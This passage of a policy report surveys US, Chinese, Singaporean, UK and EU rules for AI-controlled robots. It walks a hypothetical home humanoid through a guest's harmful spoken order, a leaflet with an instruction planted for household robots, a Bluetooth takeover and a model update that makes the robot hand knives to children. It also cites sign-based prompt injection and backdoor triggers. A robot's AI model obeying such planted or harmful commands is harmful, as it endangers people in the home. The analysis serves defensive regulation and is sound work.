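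The software in the fourth condition can run on the robot or elsewhere, and it includes AI model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A language model in the cloud can therefore help a robot meet the definition. But the definition doesn't depend on whose orders the model follows, or on whether a command is spoken or comes from a joystick.

### What counts as foreign

A robot is "foreign-produced" unless it qualifies as a "domestic end product" under the rules for the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing. The maker must manufacture it in the United States, and US components must account for more than 65% of the cost of all components:

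domestic share = cost of US components ÷ cost of all components

Suppose a humanoid's components cost $20,000, including $5,600 for foreign motors and sensors. The domestic share is 72%, which meets the current threshold. Sidley, citing the purchasing regulation, reports that the threshold rises to 75% in 2029, when a new model with the same mix of parts would fail. K&L Gates gives the 2029 threshold as 70%, which the new model would meet. The safer figure to plan for is 75%, because the determination defines "foreign-produced" by reference to the regulation.

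Parts from allied countries count as foreign, so a Japanese motor is treated the same as a Chinese one. The test also doesn't cover where engineers designed the robot or wrote its software. A Chinese company could therefore build a robot in Ohio from mostly American parts, load it with software written in China and stay off the list, though other US rules might still apply. An American company that builds its robots in Taiwan would be on the list.

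### The evidence and the remedy

K&L Gates describes three security problems that the determination cites. The first is a flaw discovered in early 2026 that let outsiders into thousands of home robots, reportedly as many as 7,000, including their cameras, microphones and maps of the home. The second is the Unitree Bluetooth flaw published in September 2025, which could spread from robot to robot. The third is a possible pre-installed backdoor, or hidden means of access, in foreign-made robot dogs, reported in April 2025. Squire Patton Boggs says the determination also draws on reports about Chinese technology in American humanoids, Chinese laser sensors and China's law on disclosing vulnerabilities.

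This evidence supports the claim that outsiders can take over robots and spy through them. But the listing doesn't require any maker to fix the flaws that make this possible. It sets no rules on passwords, encryption or signed updates for either foreign or domestic robots. A robot with a known flaw can stay on sale if the FCC authorised the model before 28 July, while a more secure successor from the same factory needs special approval. The listing also measures the cost of parts, whereas many of the flaws researchers have found in robots on sale were in software or cloud services.

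None of the three problems began with a spoken order or a printed sign. A robot's vulnerability to such commands also doesn't depend on where it was built. The planning models in the Black Hat demonstration came from Google, and the signs tested by Burbano and colleagues worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The listing could keep the next Unitree robot out of American shops, but it would not affect a US-built robot that uses the same planner.

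### Approvals from the Department of War

A maker of a covered robot can apply for a "conditional approval", which takes the robot off the list. Only the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, can grant one. The application must identify the company's owners and foreign government ties, every component's country of origin, the origin of the onboard software, and who is responsible for updates. It must also include a dated plan to establish or expand production in the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. The maker must then submit quarterly progress reports.

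Squire Patton Boggs observes that this "bears little resemblance to a product certification". The firm's summary of the required information does not include security test results, although the department may ask for more information. Applications are due by 1 January 2028. The department has no deadline for deciding, and its guidance does not describe an appeal process.

The FCC (2026) released a notice of the first approval for robots on 9 September. *FCC Grants First Robotics Ban Exemption to a Robomower Company* (Davis, 2026) reports that the approval covers four lawn mower platforms from the Swedish company Husqvarna and has no end date. Husqvarna's chief executive said the approval reflects the company's standards for quality, security and customer data. That may be true, but buyers shouldn't treat the approval as a security certificate.

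### Robots already approved for sale

The listing applies to new models. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops may keep importing and selling models that the FCC had already authorised, and owners may keep using their robots. The listing doesn't affect purchases or use by the federal government.

It could have blocked security patches. Under a rule that took effect in December 2025, equipment on the list can't go through the FCC's usual procedure for minor changes, so Sidley explains that authorised robots would have needed an exemption to receive even a patch. The FCC issued a waiver the same day, allowing software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least 1 January 2029. These include updates that fix vulnerabilities or keep the robot working.

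A firmware repair for Unitree's Bluetooth flaw would clearly qualify for the FCC's waiver. It is less clear whether an update that only makes the robot's language model more capable would qualify. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the rules after January 2029 are unsettled because the FCC tied the waiver to a future rulemaking. If the waiver lapsed without a replacement, manufacturers could be barred from repairing robots that people already own.

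Hardware changes need separate permission. *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban* (Hess, 2026) reports that Intel asked for a waiver because it feared that its machines would not receive equipment updates, which could hinder chip production in the United States. The FCC granted Intel a one-year waiver on 22 October to avoid disrupting the company's customers, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). This appears to be the waiver that *Covered List Roundup*, the law firm Wiley's review of recent decisions, describes as the first to allow hardware changes to an already authorised robot.

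The FCC also issued a further notice and updated its FAQ on 20 August, according to Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). The new definitions that Cooley (2026) describes concern power inverters, which convert electricity from sources such as solar panels. Inverters were added to the Covered List on the same day as robots.

### The dispute over country of origin

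Supporters defend the listing on security and industrial grounds. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr welcomed it as a way to secure critical supply chains. *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, published in Policy Gradients by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the listing primarily a national security measure. The article argues that the United States acted before foreign robots became as deeply embedded in homes and factories as foreign telecoms equipment did in networks. It also supports a protected market in which American makers can compete.

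A robot's country of origin matters because a government may be able to compel the maker to send a harmful software update, a risk that laboratory tests can't rule out. A test examines only the software the robot runs at the time, so even a perfect result offers little protection against a later update. China's vulnerability rules add to this concern because they require makers to report flaws to the government within two days, possibly before a fix exists.

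However, this argument is about who controls the maker and its updates, and the listing's test measures neither. The Commerce Department's rule on connected cars comes closer to addressing control, since it applies to technology with a link to China or Russia. Sidley calls that rule the closest existing comparison and notes that it phases in its bans by model year, while the robot listing took effect at once. Under the conditional approval process, makers do have to answer questions about ownership and updates, but only if their robots fail the production test.

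Squire Patton Boggs also notes that the determination's evidence is mostly about China, although the rule covers every foreign country. The firm thinks it fair to ask whether the evidence justifies treating them all alike. It doubts that a lawsuit would succeed, because courts would have to consider the national security basis of the decision and the FCC had no discretion to refuse. It advises makers in allied countries to raise the mismatch in their applications instead. According to the firm, Reuters expected the government to exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. The approval for Husqvarna fits that expectation.

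Flaws in American companies' products are further evidence that origin is a poor measure of security. SharkNinja is based in Massachusetts and Ghost Robotics, which makes the Vision 60, in Philadelphia. If the Vision 60 meets the domestic production test, the listing does not cover it, despite its flaws.

The restrictions also affect buyers. Davis complains that Americans are missing out on new mower features from other foreign brands, and that Husqvarna's current mowers cost thousands of dollars. The effect on trade could be large, judging by drones. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell 60% to 70% from a year earlier after the FCC listed the drone maker DJI. *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese robot makers were still assessing the consequences in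 early August.

K&L Gates reports that the FCC has also proposed cutting the import allowance for research and development from 4,000 foreign-produced robots to 40, which may hinder research. A security laboratory can find a Bluetooth flaw with one or two robots, so the lower limit would mainly affect trials with large fleets. The same proposal would require makers to disclose lists of hardware and software components. This could improve security more than the production test, since the software list helps a maker or researcher find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects a robot.

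### What binds a US-made robot

A robot that passes the production test still needs FCC authorisation for its radio, but that procedure deals with radio emissions and doesn't test whether a stranger can take over the machine. Other rules apply depending on where people use the robot:

| Rule | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Employers | Remove recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm |
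| Consumer Product Safety Act | Makers, importers and sellers | Report dangerous defects and carry out recalls |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Most companies | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices, including in data security |
| California's connected device law | Makers selling in California | Build in reasonable security features |

OSHA, the workplace safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guards, and on the employer's general duty in the first row. To prove a breach of that duty, OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible remedy existed. A voluntary standard such as R15.06, the US version of ISO 10218, can help prove both. Since R15.06 appears to have no rule on who may give spoken orders, OSHA would find it harder to show that the industry recognises spoken orders from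 strangers as a hazard, though published attacks may gradually make this easier.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of home robots, and companies must report a potentially dangerous defect within 24 hours of learning about it. No mandatory federal standard covers home robots specifically. In a 2018 notice on connected products, the commission considered how a safe product could become dangerous when someone changes its operating code, maliciously or by mistake. That description fits the Bluetooth intruder well, but a guest who asks for a knife changes no code, so the commission would have to treat the robot's compliance with the request as a defect in its original design. The law's wording is broad enough to allow that, but a maker wouldn't know before an accident how much caution the commission expects.

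California's law, in force since 2020, requires security features that suit the device and protect it from unauthorised access and use, among other things. Unauthorised use could include giving a robot orders, but lawmakers probably weren't thinking of a visitor speaking to a robot in someone's home. The law's only detailed rule covers passwords for devices that people can log in to from outside the local network.

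Under the federal children's online privacy rule, a recording of a child's voice is personal information, and a company that collects one through a service for children generally needs a parent's consent. The rule protects the child's privacy but doesn't limit what the child can tell a robot to do. Medical robots have stricter rules, since makers of connected medical devices must show the Food and Drug Administration how they will handle cybersecurity before the devices go on sale.

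### The Cyber Trust Mark and NIST guidance

The US government also created a voluntary security label for wireless consumer products, the Cyber Trust Mark, and the FCC adopted its rules in March 2024. The programme's lead administrator, the testing company UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025 before any product carried the label. Equipment on the Covered List isn't eligible, so a new foreign-made home robot couldn't earn the mark even if it passed the tests.

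The label's criteria come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidance. Its baseline for consumer devices includes data protection, software updates and access to interfaces. Under this baseline, only authorised people, services and components should be able to use an interface. As with several standards discussed earlier, this rule would be useful for speech if a test laboratory counted the microphone as an interface, but the baseline has no test for whose spoken orders a robot obeys.

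NIST's AI guidance deals with language more directly. A 2024 companion to its AI risk framework, written for generative models, describes direct and indirect prompt injection. A robot maker could use it to plan tests with printed signs or background speech. However, the guidance sets no pass mark or limits on movement, and it is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

### Bills in Congress

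The American Security Robotics Act, introduced in early 2026, would bar federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, from companies linked to China and other foreign adversaries. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, sponsored it, as did Representative Elise Stefanik in the House. It would close the gap that the FCC listing leaves for federal purchases. The ban would depend on which company the robot comes from rather than the cost of its parts.

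Members of both parties introduced the National Commission on Robotics Act in the House around the same time. It would create a temporary body to study American competitiveness in robotics and advise Congress. Neither bill sets a security test for US-made robots or a rule on who may give a robot spoken orders. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

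## Standards and proposals in China, Singapore and other countries

The evidence behind the US restriction is mostly about Chinese robots, and China's own rules could do more than that restriction to change how makers build them. China has more than 400 humanoid models, over half the world's total, according to industry ministry figures in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). But it has no mandatory national standard specifically for humanoids yet. It has a plan to develop many standards, along with six voluntary standards that take effect in April 2027 and proposals for nine mandatory ones that are still unfinished.

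Mandatory national standards in China carry the prefix GB, and recommended ones carry GB/T. Under China's Standardization Law, companies may not make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard. For exports, the law leaves technical requirements to the contract, so a future mandatory standard would not automatically apply to a robot built for Germany, though many makers would probably build one version for both markets.

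### The plan from February and the draft from August

On 28 February 2026, a committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a "standard system" for humanoids and embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine. *China introduces a standard framework for humanoid and embodied intelligence* (Yang and Guo, 2026) describes it as a framework with six areas. The trade site Robot Today went further in *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* (2026), crediting China with a "complete, humanoid-specific national standard".

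China's national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI is closer to an outline for future standards than to a standard that a laboratory could test a robot against. *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (环球网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, calls the system a top-level design and says the committee will now work with companies and universities to write standards within it. In *加速技术迭代,筑牢安全底线,中国首个“人形机器人标准体系”出炉* (陈, 2026), the committee's secretary-general similarly describes the system as a guide for later work.

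In August, MIIT published a draft guide for a national standards system, with comments open until 23 September. The draft calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies promoting and applying them. It also calls for a common method of grading what humanoids can do. Robot Today had described Chinese robots as already carrying such grades.

Safety and ethics form one of the six branches of China's draft guide to humanoid robot standards, according to *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (周, 2026). The article says the ethics work covers moral limits on research and use, and assessments of social impact. It mentions no rule on spoken orders or on refusing dangerous ones.

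Some of the planned standards are for places where a hijacked robot could do serious damage. *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (周, 2026) reports a June proposal for a standard on humanoids that inspect electrical substations, where wheeled robots can't reach about 30% of the inspection points. The same batch included a proposal on how humanoids connect to other systems.

### Six voluntary standards

China's market regulator announced the country's first six national standards for humanoid robots in October 2026. They take effect on 1 April 2027, according to the state broadcaster's report *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (央视网, 2026). Five set technical requirements, and the sixth describes a simulation platform for testing robots.

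Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) identifies the part on perception, GB/T 48317.2, as a recommended standard. The other humanoid standards appear to be voluntary too. 李's *涉安全生产、高新技术等领域 一批国家标准发布* (2026), which covers 515 new standards and guidance documents, lists the humanoid standards under high technology, separately from the mandatory ones.

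E Lei, who heads standards work at the Beijing humanoid robot centre that led the drafting of the motion control part, explained the main figures in an interview, 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026):

| What the standards measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Speed near people | Recommended maximum of 0.5 metres per second |
| Top stable walking speed on flat ground, without a load | At least 1 metre per second |
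| Grasping a rigid object with one arm | At least 90% success |
| Grasping a soft or fragile object | At least 85% success |
| Extracting information, and combining it | At least 95% accuracy |
| Updating the robot's measurements of its own body | At least 200 times a second |
| Calculating a whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds |

Most of these are minimum levels of ability. E Lei calls them a floor and not a ceiling. They are also far looser than the failure rates that functional safety requires. Suppose a robot only just meets the minimums for extracting information, combining it and grasping a rigid object, and its errors at each step are independent. Its chance of getting all three right is

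0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 81%

That failure rate may be acceptable for sorting parcels, where someone can pick up what the robot drops, but it would be too high for an emergency stop.

The speed limit is the figure most directly related to safety. The newspaper calls it a "red line" but also a recommendation, and the standard is voluntary. The limit would still help in a collision, because a robot's kinetic energy depends on the square of its speed. A robot that slows from 1 metre per second to 0.5 has a quarter of the energy.

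A cloud model would react too slowly to enforce the limit, so a safety controller would have to do it.

None of the requirements that E Lei describes covers network attacks, who may speak to the robot or which orders it should refuse. A rule on refusal would fit in the part on decision-making and planning, but the 95% figure measures whether the robot has its information right. A robot can understand a guest's request for a knife perfectly without having any rule for when to refuse it.

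Robot makers are helping to write the standards. Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi worked on the perception part, and Unitree's founder is a deputy chair of MIIT's humanoid committee. This is normal in standards work, and Unitree's engineers know better than most people how attackers got into its robots. Taking part also gives companies a say in how much they will have to fix.

### Nine proposals for mandatory standards

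On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked for comments on nine proposed mandatory standards. The notice, 工业和信息化部's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), sets a comment period of 3 to 9 December. One standard would cover electrical safety, another mechanical safety and a third ethical design.

These are proposals to start projects. If the authorities approve them, experts must still write the standards, consult the public and hold a technical review. It would therefore be premature to report that China has an ethics standard for humanoids.

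The proposed ethics standard has the most to do with how people and robots interact. According to 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, it would require a humanoid to:

- keep telling people that it is a robot while it is switched on
- get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact
- have a single control that turns off its emotional mode
- store biometric data in encrypted form and delete data after a set time
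- carry a unique code that nobody can alter.

It would also limit excessive emotional companionship and forbid designs that encourage emotional dependence. When an owner scraps a robot, its data would have to be irreversibly destroyed.

The rule on intimate contact requires consent before the contact happens, rather than a check of the speaker's permission. Most of the standards discussed so far have no such requirement. If "the user" means the person the robot will touch, the rule protects that person even if someone else gave the order. A similar rule could require a robot to ask before handing anyone a sharp object, but it would do little to protect a child, who might agree to take it.

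The encryption rule could cover voiceprints, which a robot has to store to recognise its owner by voice and which are normally considered biometric data. The standard would then protect the voiceprint, but it would not require the robot to use it to decide whom to obey.

Zhou and Zhang do not mention a duty to refuse dangerous orders. There is still time to add one, since serious drafting has not begun and MIIT's notice includes a form for objections.

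### An identity number for every humanoid

Several Chinese proposals would give each robot its own identity. The August draft calls for common rules on how to define, encode and read unique identifiers. In June, a platform that tracks humanoid robots from development to recycling launched in Beijing. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) says robot "ID cards" are planned. A news flash, GMT8 Press' *Android robots have "identity cards" to explore the entire lifecycle management industry* (2026), gives the code's length as 29 characters.

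Such a register could make recalls much easier. When researchers publish a flaw, the maker could work out which robots have it and contact their owners. After an accident, investigators could trace the robot's sale and repairs.

The code would be a poor password, however, because anyone who reads it from a label or a network message could repeat it, even if nobody can alter it. Codes that follow public rules are also partly predictable. To prove its identity to a server, a robot needs a unique secret key, and the maker must keep that key from strangers, which Unitree's cloud service once failed to do.

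An identifier also doesn't help a robot determine whether the person asking for the knife is its owner or a guest. It identifies only the robot, so investigators can use it to find out which robot handed over the knife.

### What China's cybersecurity experts want

The committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards deals with attacks more directly. In March 2026, its secretariat published *网络安全标准化技术研究报告*, a research report on embodied AI in industry. In it, 周, 蔡 and colleagues (2026) found no complete set of security standards for such systems, in China or abroad.

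China has a published standard for service robots, GB/T 45502-2025, which sets information security requirements and test methods to prevent data leaks and network attacks. It is voluntary, but it gives manufacturers a way to test their robots' security, which the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 does not.

周 and colleagues name three threats that match problems described earlier: attackers might feed a robot false sensor data, intercept and change its commands, or plant a hidden trigger in its AI model. The G1's chat service was vulnerable to the second because it didn't check its server's identity, and the MuTRAP experiments demonstrated the third. The report also warns that "external inducement" can lead a model to behave unreasonably, which seems broad enough to include a hostile sentence or sign.

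It recommends eight new standards. The most relevant would cover safe interaction between people and robots in factories. It would include operating permissions that change with the situation, simulations to predict an action's risks beforehand, and electronic fences around dangerous operations.

Robots that take language commands need something close to these changing permissions, since the same person might reasonably ask for a blade at a workbench but not in a crowded corridor. The rehearsal resembles PROTEA's plan checking, which raised false alarms in tests, so a standard that requires rehearsal should also limit how often the rehearsal may stop harmless work.

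So far this proposal is only a recommended title with a short description. It is meant for industry, where a worker has a job and usually a login, unlike a guest in a home kitchen.

国家标准委 (2026), the national standards administration, has ordered work on 29 mandatory standards, including one on basic security requirements for applications of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using other software. The language agent that ran the Darknavy researchers' code on a Unitree robot fits that description. If the standard covers agents inside robots and restricts the programs they may run, it could block that attack.

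### Singapore's list of missing standards

Singapore began by asking companies what they lack. In July 2025, the government agency Enterprise Singapore held a workshop with more than 140 industry representatives. The results went into ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026), which they wrote with Singapore's standards council and public research bodies. ASTM is an American organisation that develops standards and test methods.

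The white paper identifies gaps in data governance, AI safety and reliability, workplace safety, connections between different systems, and certification of quality and performance. On AI safety, it argues that existing standards are written for machines whose behaviour engineers can specify and test before use. It says the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 still mainly covers pre-programmed robots and doesn't account for vision-language-action models that keep learning after deployment.

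The criticism is fair, but learning after deployment is only part of the problem. The models in the sign and false-warning experiments obeyed the wrong words without learning anything new. A robot whose model is frozen on the day of sale could have the same weakness.

ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore also want engineers to assess functional safety and cybersecurity in one process instead of separately. This would help with the Bluetooth attacker but perhaps not with the guest. To cover the guest, the assessment would have to include legitimate commands from the wrong person as a third kind of risk, and none of the four gaps the white paper lists under AI safety covers that risk.

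For testing, the white paper proposes:

- common measures of how well a robot perceives, navigates and handles objects
- stress tests in uncertain conditions
- methods for checking how robots and people interact
- shared sets of test data
- new checks after each software update.

Tests with hostile signs, false alarms and unknown speakers would fit well in the checks on interaction. Repeating them after updates would show whether the new model is easier to fool than the old one.

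Tests also need realistic conditions. The white paper says an AI system that is 95% accurate in a controlled laboratory often falls to 60% in the field, though it names no study for these figures. If these figures are typical, errors are eight times as common in the field. This is a reason for caution about China's shared simulation platform, which lets buyers compare robots under identical conditions but doesn't show how a robot will behave in a noisy kitchen.

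Two of the paper's smaller proposals would suit spoken commands. The first is a standard set of access levels, with rules for passing permission from one person to another. The paper suggests these for remote access to robots and their logs, but a household could use them to let a guest ask a robot for a cup. The second comes from Singapore's Workplace Safety and Health Council, which recommends a culture where any team member can stop unsafe work without fear of punishment. The council also wants each emergency stop to show whether it halts one machine or a whole area. A robot that responds to a spoken "stop" would likewise need to make clear what the command halts.

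The white paper is a non-binding document for regulators, standards bodies, robot makers, integrators who install robots, building owners and large users. Large users such as hospitals may be able to act first, because they can put a test in their purchase contracts without waiting for a law.

The paper describes research budgets and industrial plans in Japan and South Korea, such as South Korea's commitment of about $2.2 billion to robotics for 2024 to 2028. These may influence which robots are built, but they don't set rules for spoken commands.

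### Britain's law for connected devices

The United Kingdom has a binding law that covers many home robots. Since 29 April 2024, rules under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 have applied to consumer products that connect to a network. Makers may not use one default password for every unit. They must publish a contact for security reports and state how long they will provide security updates.

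These duties are easy to check, but they do not cover many of the security flaws found in robots on sale. The password rule may not cover the Bluetooth keys that several Unitree models shared, or a control panel with no password, like the Reachy Mini's. The law requires makers to state how long they will provide updates but sets no minimum period. It also has no rule on spoken commands.

| Measure | Who must act | What they must do | By when | How it is tested |
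|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's six humanoid standards | Makers that choose to follow them | Reach minimum levels of ability | From 1 April 2027 | Performance tests, including in simulation |
| China's service-robot security standard | Makers that choose to follow it | Protect data and resist network attacks | Published in 2025 | Methods in the standard |
| China's nine proposals | Nobody yet | Meet rules on electrical safety, mechanical safety, ethical design and other subjects | No date yet | Not yet decided |
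| Singapore's white paper | Nobody; it invites governments and industry to take part | Develop shared tests and standards | No binding date | Proposes tests in realistic conditions |
| UK device law | Makers, importers and sellers | Meet three basic security duties | Since 29 April 2024 | Maker's own statement of compliance |

Only the British law is binding today, and it is the least demanding about how a robot moves. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which requires machines to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts, will apply about ten weeks before China's six voluntary standards. China's rules could still become more detailed than the EU's if its mandatory standards include tests for hostile or unauthorised commands, because EU law leaves makers to work out how to prove that a robot can withstand them.

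## A home robot followed through the rules: where coverage is missing

This section follows a hypothetical humanoid that goes on sale in Germany and California in February 2027. It walks, has two hands and listens through a microphone. A language model on the maker's servers plans its actions. The owner sets it up over Bluetooth, and the maker updates the model remotely. A certified safety controller limits the robot's speed and force near people.

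For simplicity, this example assumes the maker accepts that the robot is machinery and not a household appliance, so the EU's Machinery Regulation applies. It also assumes the maker builds the robot in the United States from mostly American parts, which keeps it off the FCC's Covered List. A foreign-made robot would need special approval, but the listing sets no security rules, so the answers below would be the same.

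Robots like this are close to ordinary products. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) reports that Unitree sells a home-capable humanoid for $4,900 and that Figure AI began testing its third-generation humanoid in homes in late 2025.

### A visitor gives a harmful order

A dinner guest tells the robot to take the bread knife to the four-year-old in the next room. The robot can't tell whether the guest is malicious or just not thinking, but the guest's intent determines which part of EU law applies. A command meant to cause harm is a foreseeable malicious attempt by a third party, which the control system must withstand, while a thoughtless one is foreseeable misuse, which the maker's risk assessment must include.

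The European Union's Machinery Regulation then requires the maker to design out the hazard if it can, add protective measures against what remains, and only after that warn the user. A line in the manual about supervising guests is therefore not enough if the maker could have removed or reduced the hazard.

The maker checks all this itself. Outside assessment is compulsory only for the six product categories listed in the European Parliament's summary of the law, and an ordinary planner belongs to none of them. A national authority can intervene after the sale. The regulation does not specify whether the robot must identify the speaker, which orders need permission, or how often it may get this wrong.

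In the United States, nobody checks the robot before it is sold, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission could later treat the robot's obedience as a defect and seek a recall. Ingold adds that it is unclear who would be liable for an injury: the hardware maker, the model's developer, the company that integrated the two, or an owner who gave a vague command.

### A television keeps saying "stop"

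The robot is carrying a pan of hot soup while actors in a police drama shout "stop" every few minutes. It halts each time.

The EU's rules on stopping assume that somebody presses a button, but several also suit a robot told to stop by voice. A stop must take priority over a start, an emergency stop must not create additional risks, and nothing the machine holds may fall. Normally a machine must cut the power to its motors once it has stopped, which would make a humanoid collapse. But the regulation allows an "operational stop" that leaves the power on, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state, so a robot that stops upright and keeps hold of the soup can comply.

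Restarting after a stoppage is harder because somebody must deliberately use a control meant for that purpose, unless the machine is in automatic mode and can resume without creating a hazard. If a television actor's next line is "go on" and the robot moves off, it has restarted without anyone deliberately using that control.

No rule limits how often a robot may stop for no reason. This matters if the person waiting for the soup can't get out of bed. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to protect a product's essential functions against denial-of-service attacks, but only from December 2027, and a police drama that makes the robot stop would hardly count as an attack. The American commission deals with dangerous defects, so it would deal with needless stops only if somebody got hurt because help did not arrive. ETSI's specification for voice-controlled devices requires a device to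 respond only to human voices, which does not rule out the voices of actors in the drama.

### The robot reads a printed page

While sorting the post, the robot reads a leaflet that includes an instruction for household robots to turn on the hob.

This is the clearest use of the EU duty to withstand malicious attempts. But the page could instead be a recipe with a misprint that has the oil heating for 40 minutes rather than four. Both pages give the planner text describing something to do with a hob, but the misprint isn't malicious, so the maker's duty has to come from somewhere else. The regulation also requires that foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations, but this fits less well because the person who made the misprint was not operating the robot.

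The maker again assesses its own robot. ETSI's AI security standard and the American federal guidance both cover prompt injection, but they are voluntary and neither sets a pass mark. In the United States, the main public remedy is again a recall.

### A stranger takes over by Bluetooth

The rules cover this attack much better. The Machinery Regulation's section on corruption fits it well, EU radio law protects the owner's data, and published standards contain testable requirements for logins, keys and updates.

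The maker usually checks its own work here too. The main gap is timing, because the Cyber Resilience Act's design rules start in December 2027 and a robot sold before then falls under them only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A buyer in February 2027 therefore can't count on the Act's minimum of five years of free security updates, even though a buyer of the same model in January 2028 can.

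A Californian buyer has a state law that requires reasonable security features. No federal agency tests whether a stranger can take over the robot.

### An update changes how the robot answers

One night in May, the maker replaces the language model on its servers. The new model complies with more requests, so the robot now carries knives to children when asked, which the old model refused to do. Nobody has broken in, and the update is genuine.

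EU law covers part of this, because the maker's original risk assessment must include the updates it foresees.

An unplanned change, by contrast, counts as a "substantial modification" only if it affects safety and calls for either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. The obvious fix for a model that follows commands too readily is to retrain it or edit its instructions, and neither involves those measures. So the update could make the robot more dangerous without triggering the duties that come with a substantial modification.

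The robot's records may also not show a change to the model. The robot must collect evidence of changes to the software installed on it, but this model runs on a server. An investigator could find a log showing no software changes on the day the robot began to behave differently. A maker that rents the model from another company may not know about the change either.

American product safety rules have a similar gap. Ingold writes that the commission designed its approach for products that stay much the same after they leave the factory, and suggests borrowing from medical device regulation, which lets a maker get approval in advance for certain kinds of software change. For this robot, advance approval might cover a new model that understands more accents, but not one that carries out orders the old model refused.

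### The five events against the rules

In the table, "covered" means a rule clearly applies and a maker can find out how to comply with it. "Partly covered" means a rule applies only to part of the problem, or gives no way to tell how much protection is enough. The marks are for a robot sold in early 2027. The standards in the last column are voluntary.

| Event | EU machinery law | EU radio and cybersecurity law | US law | Published standards |
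|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor's harmful order | **Partly covered:** the maker must reduce foreseeable risks, but no rule settles who may give orders | **Not covered:** the visitor breaks no security | **Partly covered:** a recall is possible after sale | **Partly covered:** ETSI recommends voice recognition but doesn't require it |
| Television says "stop" | **Partly covered:** the robot must stop and restart safely, but may stop needlessly | **Not covered:** nobody attacks the network or the data | **Not covered:** needless stops alone are not a dangerous defect | **Partly covered:** devices must ignore non-human voices, but not actors |
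| Instruction on a page | **Partly covered:** the robot must withstand malicious attempts, but there is no test | **Not covered:** the duties now in force concern networks and data | **Partly covered:** a recall is possible after sale | **Partly covered:** developers must test for prompt injection, with no pass mark |
| Bluetooth takeover | **Covered:** connections must not create hazards, and the safeguards are well known | **Partly covered:** data and networks are protected, but not movement | **Partly covered:** California requires reasonable security, but there is no general federal rule | **Covered:** requirements for logins, keys and updates are testable |
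| Model update | **Partly covered:** planned updates need assessment, but a change in the cloud may escape the log | **Not covered:** the update is genuine | **Partly covered:** a recall is possible, but nobody checks the change | **Partly covered:** security tests exist, but none for which orders the robot obeys |

Thirteen of the 20 marks are "partly covered", and both "covered" marks are in the Bluetooth row. A few marks would change under a different reading of the law. For instance, if a court decided that a model that follows instructions on a leaflet has a security vulnerability, the Cyber Resilience Act would partly cover the printed page from December 2027.

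### Do general duties already cover everything?

The best argument against writing new rules is that the machinery column has no "not covered" entries. The regulation requires the maker to define how people will use and misuse the robot, identify the hazards, estimate each risk from its severity and probability, decide whether it needs reducing, and reduce it if so. Anyone who follows these steps honestly will think of guests, televisions, leaflets, intruders and updates. Leaving the method to the maker also keeps the law from going out of date, whereas a detailed rule about speech might be outdated within a year or two.

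Extra rules also cost money. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a technology industry association, estimates that dropping a second AI assessment for machinery would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues instead that strict requirements are necessary where AI protects workers from injury. But both concern AI that performs a safety function, and a planner that takes orders usually doesn't perform one.

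The objection is correct that EU law already applies to all five events, but it fails for the United States, where no general federal rule requires the seller of a home robot to carry out such an assessment beforehand. Even in the EU, a duty to reduce a risk is hard to apply without an agreed way to measure it.

Suppose the maker tries 300 harmful orders from strangers and the robot refuses them all. By the Wilson method used earlier, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.26%. If each home hears one such order a month, a fleet of 10,000 robots could obey up to

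0.0126 × 12 × 10,000 ≈ 1,500 harmful orders a year

The monthly figure is invented for this example, but the maker would have to invent one too. A competitor might try only 30 orders and also conclude that the risk is low. An authority comparing the two technical files would have no agreed test method to determine whether 30 orders were too few, and without a pass mark it couldn't decide whether 1,500 was too many.

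The regulation also lets a maker fall short of an objective that the state of the art makes unreachable, provided the maker comes as close to it as possible. This is sensible for noise or vibration, which engineers measure in standard ways. For language models, the state of the art changes with every release and has no common measure, so even a careless maker can claim to have come as close as possible.

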